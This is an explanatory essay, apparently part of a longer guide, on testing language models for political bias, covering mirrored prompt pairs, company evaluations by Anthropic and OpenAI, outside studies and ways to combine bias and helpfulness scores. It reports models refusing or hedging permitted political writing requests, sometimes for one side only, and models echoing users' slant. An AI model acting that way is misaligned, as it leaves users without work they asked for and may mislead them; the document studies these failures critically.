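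Even an issue that exists everywhere can be associated with the left in one country and the right in another. The scale at the start of this section counts support for price controls as left-wing, but in 2021 and 2022 Viktor Orbán's right-wing government in Hungary capped the prices of fuel and some foods. A Hungarian model's answer in favor of such caps would count as left-wing on this scale, though it might only reflect the government's position.

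The political centre can also differ between countries and change over time. Debevc and colleagues point out that zero on the Political Compass needn't match average opinion in any country, and that the test has barely changed since 2001. Supporting publicly funded healthcare for everyone is a mainstream position in Britain but a partisan one in the United States, so a model that gives the same answer in both countries is at a different distance from the local centre in each.

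Translating a test doesn't settle which politics it measures. When Debevc and colleagues changed the language, the personas they had assigned to the larger models mostly kept their positions relative to one another. To the researchers, this suggests that the models apply much the same political map in every language, with small shifts caused by translation and word choice. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found only small differences between countries, but they compared just three, all English-speaking democracies.

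Ceron and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing a model's answers with those that parties in each country gave to the same statements. A tester can then say which national parties a model agrees with, without first deciding what is left-wing. The method requires a questionnaire that local parties have answered. For regions with little data, *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses a panel of language models alongside other sources of ratings. If those models learned their politics mainly from American texts, they could reintroduce the US axis, so a tester should compare their ratings with those of people who know the country.

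## Testing whether opposing political requests are treated alike

A user who asks for the best case against rent caps has already chosen the side, so a stance score, which measures the side an answer takes, is not enough to test fairness. The tester also has to compare how well the model argues each side. If the essay for caps gives five arguments and the essay against gives three arguments and several caveats, the model has served one user better than the other, even though both got the position they asked for.

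Let x be the request in favour and x′ its mirror, and let y and y′ be the model's answers. If s(y) is the stance of an answer, and t(y) is a list of treatment features such as depth, tone and hedging, the requirement is

s(y′) = −s(y) and D(t(y), t(y′)) ≤ tolerance.

D is the treatment distance. The requirement applies to requests for advocacy. When a user asks an open question, the model's own stance also matters.

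### Comparing features instead of texts

A tester can compare the answers to a yes-or-no question and its negation directly by swapping the labels on one of them. This doesn't work for essays, because reversing each claim in an essay doesn't produce the case an opponent would make. Reversing "Caps protect tenants from sudden increases" gives "Caps don't protect tenants from sudden increases", but opponents of rent caps usually argue that caps discourage building, a point the original essay may never mention. Swapping names also fails, because an account of one senator's voting record becomes false when the name is changed to another senator's. Good answers to opposing requests have different content, so the tester has to compare features that both answers share.

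Here are some invented figures for the two essays. The last column shows how much two answers to the same request typically differ.

| Feature | Case for caps | Case against caps | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sources cited | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sentences of caveat | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Words | 620 | 540 | 100 |

Dividing each gap by the typical difference gives 2, 2, 3 and 0.8, which average 1.95. The essays therefore differ about twice as much as two answers to the same request would. A tester who compared only their length would have missed this difference.

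Adding features can also make a test too strict. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) points out that models would rarely pass a test that required words like "although" to appear in the same position in both answers.

As with changes towards a user's politics, the tester should also record which side got the better answer in each pair, because the distance doesn't show this.

### Building the pairs

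The simplest mirrored pairs insert opposing stances on one issue into the same sentence template. Both prompts need to be equally specific. "Argue that cities should cap rents" and "Argue that governments should stay out of housing" make a poor pair because the second request is broader, and a broader request may produce a vaguer essay whichever side it favours.

Pairs of politicians or parties are harder to match. *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, describes a September 2026 test by the publicist Erica Knight. She asked ChatGPT to improve a promotional post about Vice President J.D. Vance, and it declined to strengthen a political endorsement. It then improved a promotional post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

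This looks like unequal treatment, but one pair isn't enough to establish it. The posts may have differed in more than the name, and the result may be partly due to chance. If ChatGPT refused 30% of such requests no matter whom they praised, it would refuse exactly one request in 42% of pairs. A better test would put each name into both posts and run each of the four combinations about 20 times.

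Some political leaders aren't counterparts. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports that chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones. Requiring equal criticism would assume that the leaders deserved it equally. A tester can instead ask a narrower question, such as whether each leader's government has jailed journalists, to check whether the model applies the same standard to everyone.

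### When the two sides aren't alike

Even in a well-worded pair of opposing requests, one side can have more evidence than the other. Suppose 20 good studies find that rent caps reduce building and two find that they increase it. A model could write equally well-supported essays for both claims only by leaving studies out of one or inventing them for the other. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions research in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased when the facts favored one side. Andy Hall, whom Stanford GSB interviewed about his research on perceived slant, thinks users may see bias even in a matter-of-fact tone.

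A developer could excuse almost any imbalance by saying that the evidence favoured one side, so it helps to judge the features separately. The model's willingness to write, its tone and its effort to find the best available arguments should match across opposing requests, but the number of studies cited and the confidence of the conclusions may depend on the evidence.

The risk of harm can differ too. "Write a speech urging tenants to occupy empty flats" and "Write a speech urging owners to keep flats empty" have the same form, but only the speech to tenants calls for breaking the law. A model that refuses to write that speech isn't necessarily favouring owners. A closer match would be a speech urging landlords to cut off the heating of tenants who are behind on rent. That pair would test whether the model applies the same standard to both sides. People disagree about what counts as harmful,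 so the tester should decide this before reading any answers.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, accepts that treating sides symmetrically can be unjust when one is much more powerful. A tenant facing eviction, for example, may well need more help than a property company with its own lawyers. This seems to justify giving the tenant more practical advice, but not writing a weaker essay for someone who opposes rent caps.

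Public support can also differ. If 60% of people want a moderate rent cap, 35% want none and 5% want to abolish private renting, pairing abolition with no cap compares a fringe position with a mainstream one. Stray would give space to positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups per issue. He sees little point in including flat-earth arguments for most people who ask about the shape of the earth, but would include them for a user who believes the earth is flat, or if a policy debate depended on the question.

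A position's level of support matters more for some requests than for others. An overview of the debate can reasonably give less space to abolition, but a user who asks for the best case for it should still get a competent essay. Testers can check their pairs by showing the prompts, without answers, to people from both sides and asking whether the prompts are fair counterparts.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation

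In November 2025, Anthropic published the results of an automated test that it had designed itself. It covers 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task, which makes 1,350 pairs of prompts. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story, evaluating evidence and giving an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, graded the answers on these criteria:

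- even-handedness: whether the two answers are similarly helpful;
- opposing perspectives: how far each answer acknowledges counterarguments, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- refusals: how far each answer avoids doing what the user asked.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the test data, lists different features for the grader to use in assessing even-handedness, depending on the task. The features are evidence and persuasiveness for arguments; originality, execution and how engaging the text is for creative writing; and coverage, clarity and accuracy for explanations.

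To score even-handedness, the grader chooses between A (the first response is better), B (the second is better) and C (they are similarly helpful). A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives C a probability above 0.5, and the final score is the percentage of pairs that pass. This cutoff discards a lot of information. A model that gets 0.55 on every pair scores 100%, while a model that gets 0.99 on nine pairs and 0.40 on the tenth scores 90%, although its average is 0.93.

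For the other two criteria, the program adds the probabilities of the ratings that count as hedging or refusal (4 and 5, for example) for each answer, then averages the two sums in each pair. The resulting rates don't show whether a model treats the two sides alike. A refusal rate of 5% could mean that the model refused both requests in 5% of pairs, or only one side's request in 10% of pairs. One-sided refusals should lower the even-handedness score, but two equally unhelpful refusals could be rated "similarly helpful", so readers need both the score and the rates.

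| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Anthropic tells Claude in its system prompt to be even-handed, and has found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt, so its five-point gap to Sonnet 4.5 may partly reflect the set-up. Anthropic describes the differences among the top four models as very small.

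A score of 95% leaves about 68 uneven pairs. These would show a clear political bias if the weaker answer nearly always went to the same side, but might be mostly noise if it went to each side equally often. The published percentages don't distinguish these cases, but anyone who reruns the test can, because the grader's choice between A and B shows which side got the better answer.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of responses, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which put it below Grok 4 and Llama 4, and corrected the figure 11 days later. Anthropic counts a higher rate as better, but the top rating on the scale describes a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out, which is a poor response to a request for a persuasive essay.

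### Where a second grader disagreed

Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts, and it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.76 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. In a similar test with human graders, agreement was only 85%.

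The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but only remarked that the issue was complex, or in which both responses helped but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked these pairs as failures. The graders applied different standards of equal treatment, so whether 66% is a fair score for Llama 4 depends partly on which standard the reader accepts.

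The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across models. There were only six models, and Llama 4 scored far below the rest, so the correlation could mostly reflect agreement that Llama 4 did worst.

The hedging results depended even more on the grader. Anthropic had to lower the threshold for Claude's probabilities from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's grades. GPT-5 evidently found more hedging than Claude did at the published threshold, so the 46% and 35% figures are useful only for comparing models under the same grader.

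### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that the company is working with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations.

These scores are not directly comparable with later ones. For the release of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic changed how it grades responses in unusual formats, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly. Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness, and all three scored higher when they reasoned before answering.

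In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the older Opus 4.8, when asked to argue for a position, was more likely to give one side a fuller answer or attach disclaimers to only one side. Opus 5 more often argued both sides with similar commitment and caveats. In the consumer app, it also acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of responses, up from 59.5%, and refused less often.

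Anthropic infers that the model became fairer without engaging less. But if the company still uses the scale it published in 2025, the grader put about three quarters of the responses at the hedged end. The users in this test who ask for one-sided essays may have got less of what they wanted.

The latest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Mythos 5.1, still graded by a Claude model, scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of something. Only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs now count as uneven. Since people agreed on just 85% of pairs in the earlier check, the test is probably of little use for measuring further improvements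 at this level.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. In one charged liberal prompt, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", while in its conservative counterpart, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used at the border.

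As in Anthropic's test, the developer wrote the rules and its own model did the grading. GPT-5 thinking scored each response separately from 0 (no bias) to 1, considering these axes:

- user invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds;
- user escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's slant;
- personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own;
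- asymmetric coverage: stressing one legitimate perspective over others when the user hasn't asked for one side only;
- political refusals: declining to engage without a valid reason under OpenAI's own rules.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference responses, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so readers would need to know the reference score to judge how much bias the models' scores represent.

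All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. This asymmetry may come from the models or from the prompts, which aren't mirrored pairs. The liberal prompts may be more provocative than the conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If 1% of responses were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

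GPT-5 can do well on OpenAI's test and worse on Anthropic's without either result being wrong. Suppose a model writes one essay for rent caps and one against, both in an acceptable tone, but includes far better evidence in one. OpenAI's coverage axis doesn't apply because each user asked for only one side, but Anthropic's paired comparison would show the gap. If a model instead agrees enthusiastically with every user, left or right, its answers may be rated equally helpful in the paired comparison, but OpenAI's grader should penalise both for escalation.

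### Tests from outside the companies

Researchers outside the companies have mostly measured stance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study from before this year's Swedish election, in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts across 77 writing tasks and 107 issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. A model that is neutral on average may still argue better for one side than the other when asked, so this study complements the developers' tests but can't confirm them.

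Results can depend on whether a model is tested through its consumer app or its developer interface. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on a study by the design studio Convovo of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. When asked through a developer interface to name one candidate without hedging, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question. A test of treatment in the apps would therefore find equal refusals, while a test of stance through the developer interface finds strong and opposite preferences.

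The study also points to differences in web search that the text of an answer may not reveal. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that ChatGPT searched the web more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, while Grok was more likely to look up both. OpenAI's evaluation excludes web search.

### What neutrality could mean

To choose the right distance, testers have to decide what a neutral model would do. Each answer gives them something different to measure, and a flawed model could pass any one of these tests.

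| A neutral model would … | The tester measures | A flawed model that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Treat mirrored requests alike | Treatment distance within each pair | One that hedges every essay into uselessness |
| Take a middle position | Distance from the political centre | One that can argue only for compromises |
| State only facts | Factual errors | One that selects true facts for one side |
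| Leave opinions unchanged | Users' views before and after | One that hides good arguments |
| Satisfy both sides equally | Approval among each side's supporters | One that tells both sides a comforting falsehood |

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what is neutral, a moderate opinion is also a political position, and developers' choices throughout training can introduce bias. The brief therefore proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to single outputs, whole systems or the ecosystem of available models, though a mirrored pair tests only outputs. Ruth Appel co-wrote both this brief and Anthropic's evaluation, so the two aren't entirely independent.

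Opposite biases in different models could cancel out. A user who picked Grok or GPT-6.1 Sol at random in the Convovo study would have got a Republican recommendation slightly less than half the time. Hall sees some merit in offering models with different politics, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. Stray thinks offering such a choice isn't enough, partly because it leaves users in bubbles that suit them.

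Governments may have their own definitions of political bias. Axios reports that a US executive order requires companies that do business with the government to provide politically unbiased chatbots, but defines bias partly by the government's positions on contested issues such as diversity programmes. A metric based on that definition would partly measure how much a model agrees with the government.

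Stray also argues that a model can change people's minds and still be neutral. In an experiment he cites, talking about politics with several language models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He doesn't think this shift alone is evidence of bias, because good arguments should persuade people. A model trained to have no effect on votes might withhold such arguments, or even lie, to keep users from changing their minds.

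His alternative is *maximum equal approval*. The tester shows an answer to people on each side of an issue and asks whether it fairly includes their view, alongside others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that both sides share. Suppose a survey about four answers to "Should cities cap rents?" gives these results:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
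|---|---|---|
| Argues for caps | 90% | 20% |
| Lists three points for each side | 55% | 55% |
| Explains each side's best case in detail | 62% | 58% |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 15% | 15% |

Stray asks for the same percentage of each side to approve of an answer, which selects the list of three points. He also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which selects the detailed answer, because at least 58% of each side approves of it. The second definition seems better, since hardly anyone gains from choosing an answer that both sides like less, and survey percentages will rarely be exactly equal.

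This definition has the advantage of letting the people concerned decide what is fair, instead of relying on a developer's model. But if one side is harder to please, equalising approval will shift the answers towards that side. Stray acknowledges that partisans tend to see even careful coverage as biased, and that on some questions perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of the best answer.

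A tester could adapt the survey to mirrored pairs by asking supporters of rent caps to judge the essay in favour, and opponents to judge the essay against. Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, but its evaluation relies on model graders to compare the essays. Suppose 80% of supporters approve of their essay and only 50% of opponents approve of theirs. The tester should also show each group an essay by one of its own advocates, to check how much of the 30-point gap comes from the model. If those essays get 82% and 55%, the model's essays fall short of the advocates' by 2 points among supporters and 5 among opponents, and most of the gap comes from the readers.

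## Using several metrics together

An essay for rent caps and an essay against them should be far apart in a stance test but close together in a treatment test. A single distance metric can't work for both tests, because it gives each pair of texts only one number.

Adding a stance distance to a treatment distance doesn't help. Suppose each runs from 0 to 2, and two models respond to the mirrored requests like this:

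| Essays | Stance distance | Treatment distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for caps, one against, equally good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both for caps, one much worse | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sums are equal, although one model served both users well and the other wrote the opponent of rent caps a poor essay for the wrong side. A tester could add the treatment distance to the amount by which the stance distance falls short of 2, which gives 0 for the first model and 4 for the second. The result is no longer a distance, because two identical essays would score 2 instead of 0. It would also be wrong for paraphrased prompts, where the stance should stay the same.

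Even when one distance suits the test, a model can also often get a good score through a shortcut. The model that refuses to discuss housing does this on paraphrases. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model avoids hostile language but explains one side's behaviour by its circumstances and the other's by personal fault. It might say that tenants miss payments because wages are low, and that landlords raise rents because they are greedy. A metric that only counts insults would score the two explanations as equally fair.

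### Scoring balance and helpfulness separately

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to block such shortcuts in political answers. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, study what they call covert political bias, where a model states no political position but treats the two sides differently.

The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each prompt asks the model to call a subject good, bad, right or wrong, using one of five templates, such as "Argue that …" or "Tell me how …", which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same verdict on opposing subjects, so a fair model should praise or criticise both with similar effort.

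GPT-5.5 grades the answers in two ways:

- For *Sentiment Consistency*, it reads both answers and rates the difference in their rhetoric as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A list of 38 techniques, such as loaded words and one-sided scepticism, serves as a guide.
- For *Helpfulness Consistency*, it reads one answer at a time and rates it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, heavy hedging and moralising lower the rating.

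A program averages the ratings and converts them to percentages, where higher is better.

Phan and colleagues want their Sentiment and Helpfulness scores each to expose a shortcut that the other would miss. A model that hedges every answer should do well on Sentiment and badly on Helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus, an old Anthropic model, fits this pattern. It scored 48.6% on Sentiment, higher than any other model that Phan and colleagues hadn't trained themselves, but only 24.4% on Helpfulness, the lowest score in the paper.

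The other shortcut is to agree uncritically with whatever the prompt implies. According to the paper, such a model does well on Helpfulness but badly on Sentiment, because each answer manipulates the reader in the direction the prompt suggests. This claim is less convincing, because the Sentiment judge is instructed to look for asymmetry between the two answers, and a model that exaggerates the virtues of Obama and Reagan equally has treated them alike. On the "Argue that …" template, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% on Helpfulness and 71.0% on Sentiment, the highest Sentiment score for that template. Its answers may have been accurate, but the result shows that committing fully to nearly every request needn't lower the Sentiment score. To catch uncritical agreement, a tester would need another measure, such as factual accuracy or the escalation axis in OpenAI's evaluation.

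### Helpfulness Consistency is an average

Helpfulness Consistency is an average, like Anthropic's refusal rate, so despite its name it doesn't measure how far apart two answers are. A model scores 50% whether it partially helps both sides or fully helps one and refuses the other.

A very high average limits the gap in helpfulness between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can be at most twice the amount by which their average falls short of 1. A model with an average of 0.951 therefore has an average gap of at most 0.098, while a model at 0.763 could have one as large as 0.474. For most of the models in the paper, the average is low enough that it is weak evidence of equal treatment. Since ratings for single answers are available, a tester could also subtract one from the other in each pair and publish the average difference for each side.

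### Training a model on both scores

Phan and colleagues used similar judges to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a political position or figure is, and answers to these earned a reward for helpfulness alone.

The other half were open requests of the form "Tell me about …". For each subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The training judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, then placed each new answer on a five-point scale between these two and rated its helpfulness. The reward was the points for balance multiplied by the points for helpfulness. The last column shows what the reward would have been if the two had been added instead.

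| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Somewhat slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but noncommittal | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the metrics together gives a useless answer the same score as a strongly slanted one, and a noncommittal answer the same score as one that is informative but somewhat slanted. Multiplying them gives the useless answer a score of zero.

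Training raised Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best existing model in the main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The trained model also scored highest on both measures when Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek V4 Pro was the grader, although its Sentiment Consistency fell to 45.2% with DeepSeek.

Some of the gain may come from training for this test, since the training judge used the same list of techniques as the test, and one test template has the same form as the helpfulness prompts. But Sentiment also rose by more than 30 points on the other four templates. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which are worded quite differently, the share of even-handed pairs rose from 82% to 98%. The trained model is still far from neutral by the test's standard. If a slight bias earns half marks, a score of 61.5% means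 the judge found bias in at least 38.5% of the pairs.

Training also changed the model's stance, though that was not its purpose. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between US policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney is at 9.5. After training, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. A developer who measured only how the model treated opposing subjects would have missed this shift.

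### How the weights decide the ranking

To rank models by both scores, a tester has to decide how much each one counts. Three of the models in the paper show how much depends on this:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 38.0 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| Helpfulness | 76.3 | 72.8 | 82.9 |
| Average with equal weights | 57.2 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Average with 60% on Sentiment | 53.3 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
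| Average with 40% on Sentiment | 61.0 | 59.9 | 62.2 |

GPT-5.5 leads only if the weight on Sentiment is between about 49% and 58%, a range that includes equal weights. Gemini leads at 60% and Mistral at 40%. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment, because it treats a point of balance as worth exactly as much as a point of helpfulness. Users who want a balanced overview and users who want a persuasive speech would disagree about that.

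Adding another score can also change the ranking. Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 91% on Anthropic's test. The two models tie if we average all three scores.

The differences at equal weights are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 leads Mistral by 0.2 points, and chance can easily move a score based on 1,000 pairs by a full point. The lead also depends on GPT-5.5 grading the answers itself. With any of the other three judges, Mistral has the highest average of these three models.

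A model that does better on every score ranks higher whatever the weights. Grok 4.1 Fast beats the other three models on both scores, so it ranks first. A tester should look for such cases first, because they determine part of the ranking without anyone having to decide which score matters more. They become rarer as the number of scores grows. If two models are equally good overall and the scores are independent, one of them beats the other on every score half the time with two scores, but only about 3% of the time with six.

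### Other ways to combine scores

Averaging is only one option, and the alternatives disagree about the same three models.

| Rule | Best of the three | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report both scores | None | Leaves the decision to the reader |
| Require 35% on Sentiment and 75% on Helpfulness | GPT-5.5 | The choice of minimums decides the winner |
| Require 40% and 70% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | As above |
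| Require 30% and 80% | Mistral Medium 3.5 | As above |
| Take the worse score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ignores the better score |
| Multiply the scores | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hard to interpret |
| Average the scores | GPT-5.5 | A high score can make up for a terrible one |

Setting a minimum standard for each metric makes sense when failing one should rule a model out. A public library might refuse to offer any chatbot that turns down one side's requests more than 2% of the time, however good its essays are. The tester should be able to justify the cutoff without relying on the models' own results, for example by measuring how well human writers do on the same prompts. Because a small difference can decide whether a model passes, the tester also needs enough answers to distinguish models just above the cutoff from those just below it.

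Taking the worse score works only if the scores are on comparable scales. In the main comparison, every model has a lower Sentiment score than Helpfulness score, so this rule ranks them by Sentiment alone. The Sentiment judge may be stricter, so the lower scores don't show that balance is these models' greater weakness.

Multiplying the scores avoids part of this problem, because halving every Sentiment score would halve every product and leave the models' ranking unchanged. It also penalises models that do well on only one score. A model that scores 100% and 0% has an average of 50% but a product of zero.

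Whether a model appears to have improved can also depend on the rule used to combine its scores. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. The instructions raised Sentiment from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered Helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%, while the lower of the two scores rose by 11.5 points and the product rose slightly, from 25.3% to 26.6%. Only the separate scores show that the model became more balanced and less useful, a change that a user would notice.

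The result also depends on whether the tester combines the scores for each answer or only after averaging them. Suppose a model gives balanced but useless answers on half the subjects and useful but slanted answers on the other half. It averages 50% on each score, and the product of the averages is 25%. If the tester instead multiplies the scores for each answer and then averages the products, the result is zero, because no answer was both balanced and useful. The training reward combined the scores for each answer, which is the better choice when every user should get an answer that is both balanced and useful.

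### Keeping six signals apart

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, don't combine their scores at all. They studied stereotypes about groups such as women or religious minorities, and they compared models with one another instead of comparing a model's answers. For each pair of models, they report a list of six measures:

- accuracy on questions where the context gives the answer;
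- a bias score, which runs from −100 (against the stereotype) to 100 (in line with it);
- histograms of the answers;
- the cosine distance between the counts of each answer;
- the share of one model's committed answers that the other replaces with "unknown";
- the similarity of the models' internal states.

In tests of 30 models on more than a million prompts, the measures often disagreed. For example, GPT-4o mini looked neutral on a test that offered "unknown" as an option, because it frequently chose that answer, but it favoured women on a test with only two options.

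Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, had an odd effect on LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The tuned model replaced many committed answers with "unknown", which looks like an improvement, but its bias score on questions with no clear answer rose from 11.95 to 15.71. Jeong and colleagues explain that it had mostly dropped answers that went against the stereotype. Here is an invented example with 100 such questions:

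| | In line with the stereotype | Against it | Unknown | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| After tuning | 35 | 10 | 55 | 25 |

The bias score here is the first column minus the second. If the tuned model's only changes were to "unknown", it changed 35 of 80 committed answers, or 44%. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that tuning had made the model fairer.

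Jeong and colleagues compared matching layers of base and tuned models and found that their internal states remained very similar, with scores above 0.94. They take this as evidence that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them. That may be true, but a high overall similarity is weak evidence for it, because a small change in a model's internal states could make a large difference to one kind of answer. Similarly, adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes its embedding very little.

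Keeping the signals separate still leaves choices to make. In the paper's example, a start-up picks a chatbot by comparing bias profiles, applying limits on fairness and usefulness, and then considering cost. It chooses Gemma 3 over GPT-4 because the two have similar profiles and GPT-4 declines to answer more often. The example is better read as an illustration than as a result, since the paper lists GPT-4o mini among its tested models but not GPT-4. The start-up has to set the limits itself, and they serve the same purpose as the minimums in the table of rules.

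### Two signals in one answer

Separate measures can give conflicting results even within a single answer. A model might choose "neutral" when asked about rent caps, then explain its choice by listing only their benefits. *BiAxisAudit* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) scores the option and the explanation in the same response, whereas Moore and colleagues compared chosen options with paragraphs written for a different prompt.

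Eight models each responded to 200 statements that express stereotypes, in 401 prompt templates, which makes 80,200 responses per model. A fixed rule coded the choice or rating in each response that had one. A panel of three judge models coded the explanation without seeing the choice. On average, 63.6% of the responses that showed bias did so in only the choice or only the explanation. Meta's LLaMA-3 70B ranked fourth of the eight for bias in its choices (13.8%) and first for bias in its explanations (25.5%).

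These disagreements can cancel out, which Gan and colleagues call the cancellation trap. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 10 show bias only in the choice, 10 only in the explanation and 5 in both. Both measures then give a bias rate of 15%, even though they agree on only 5 of the 25 biased responses. The tester can spot this by comparing the measures response by response as well as in total.

The tester then has to decide which responses count as biased. Counting those with bias in either place (the wider rule) gives 25%, and counting only those with bias in both (the narrower rule) gives 5%. Gan and colleagues prefer the wider rule because an audit before release must not miss any bias. They also prove that checking only one place never finds more bias than the wider rule does, but this is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that the wider rule gives the right answer. The wider rule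 also includes the false positives of both measures. If each measure wrongly flags 5% of fair responses, independently of the other, the wider rule flags almost 10% of them and the narrower rule 0.25%.

The format of the prompt had an even larger effect. One model's bias rate rose from about 6% when it had to judge a statement to 78% when it had to choose between options. Gan and colleagues describe the formats as preserving the prompt's meaning, but that is doubtful, because someone can reject the statement "Landlords are greedier than tenants" and still pick landlords when forced to say which group is greedier. Some of the difference may be a reasonable response to a different question.

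### The case for one number

Combining several metrics into a single score makes it easier to choose a model. Buyers can compare many models quickly, and a developer can see whether a new version is better than the last. Training also needs a single number as the reward, which is why Phan and colleagues had to settle on a formula. Publishing a single score also gives a developer fewer chances to advertise whichever result is most flattering.

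*HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, combines its results into one score using openly stated weights. It weights results 3:2:1 by how much harm a biased model could do in each use, with the lowest weight for uses such as news summaries and general chatbots. The paper says that these harm categories involve subjective judgement and that users can change the weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the score if the separate results are also available.

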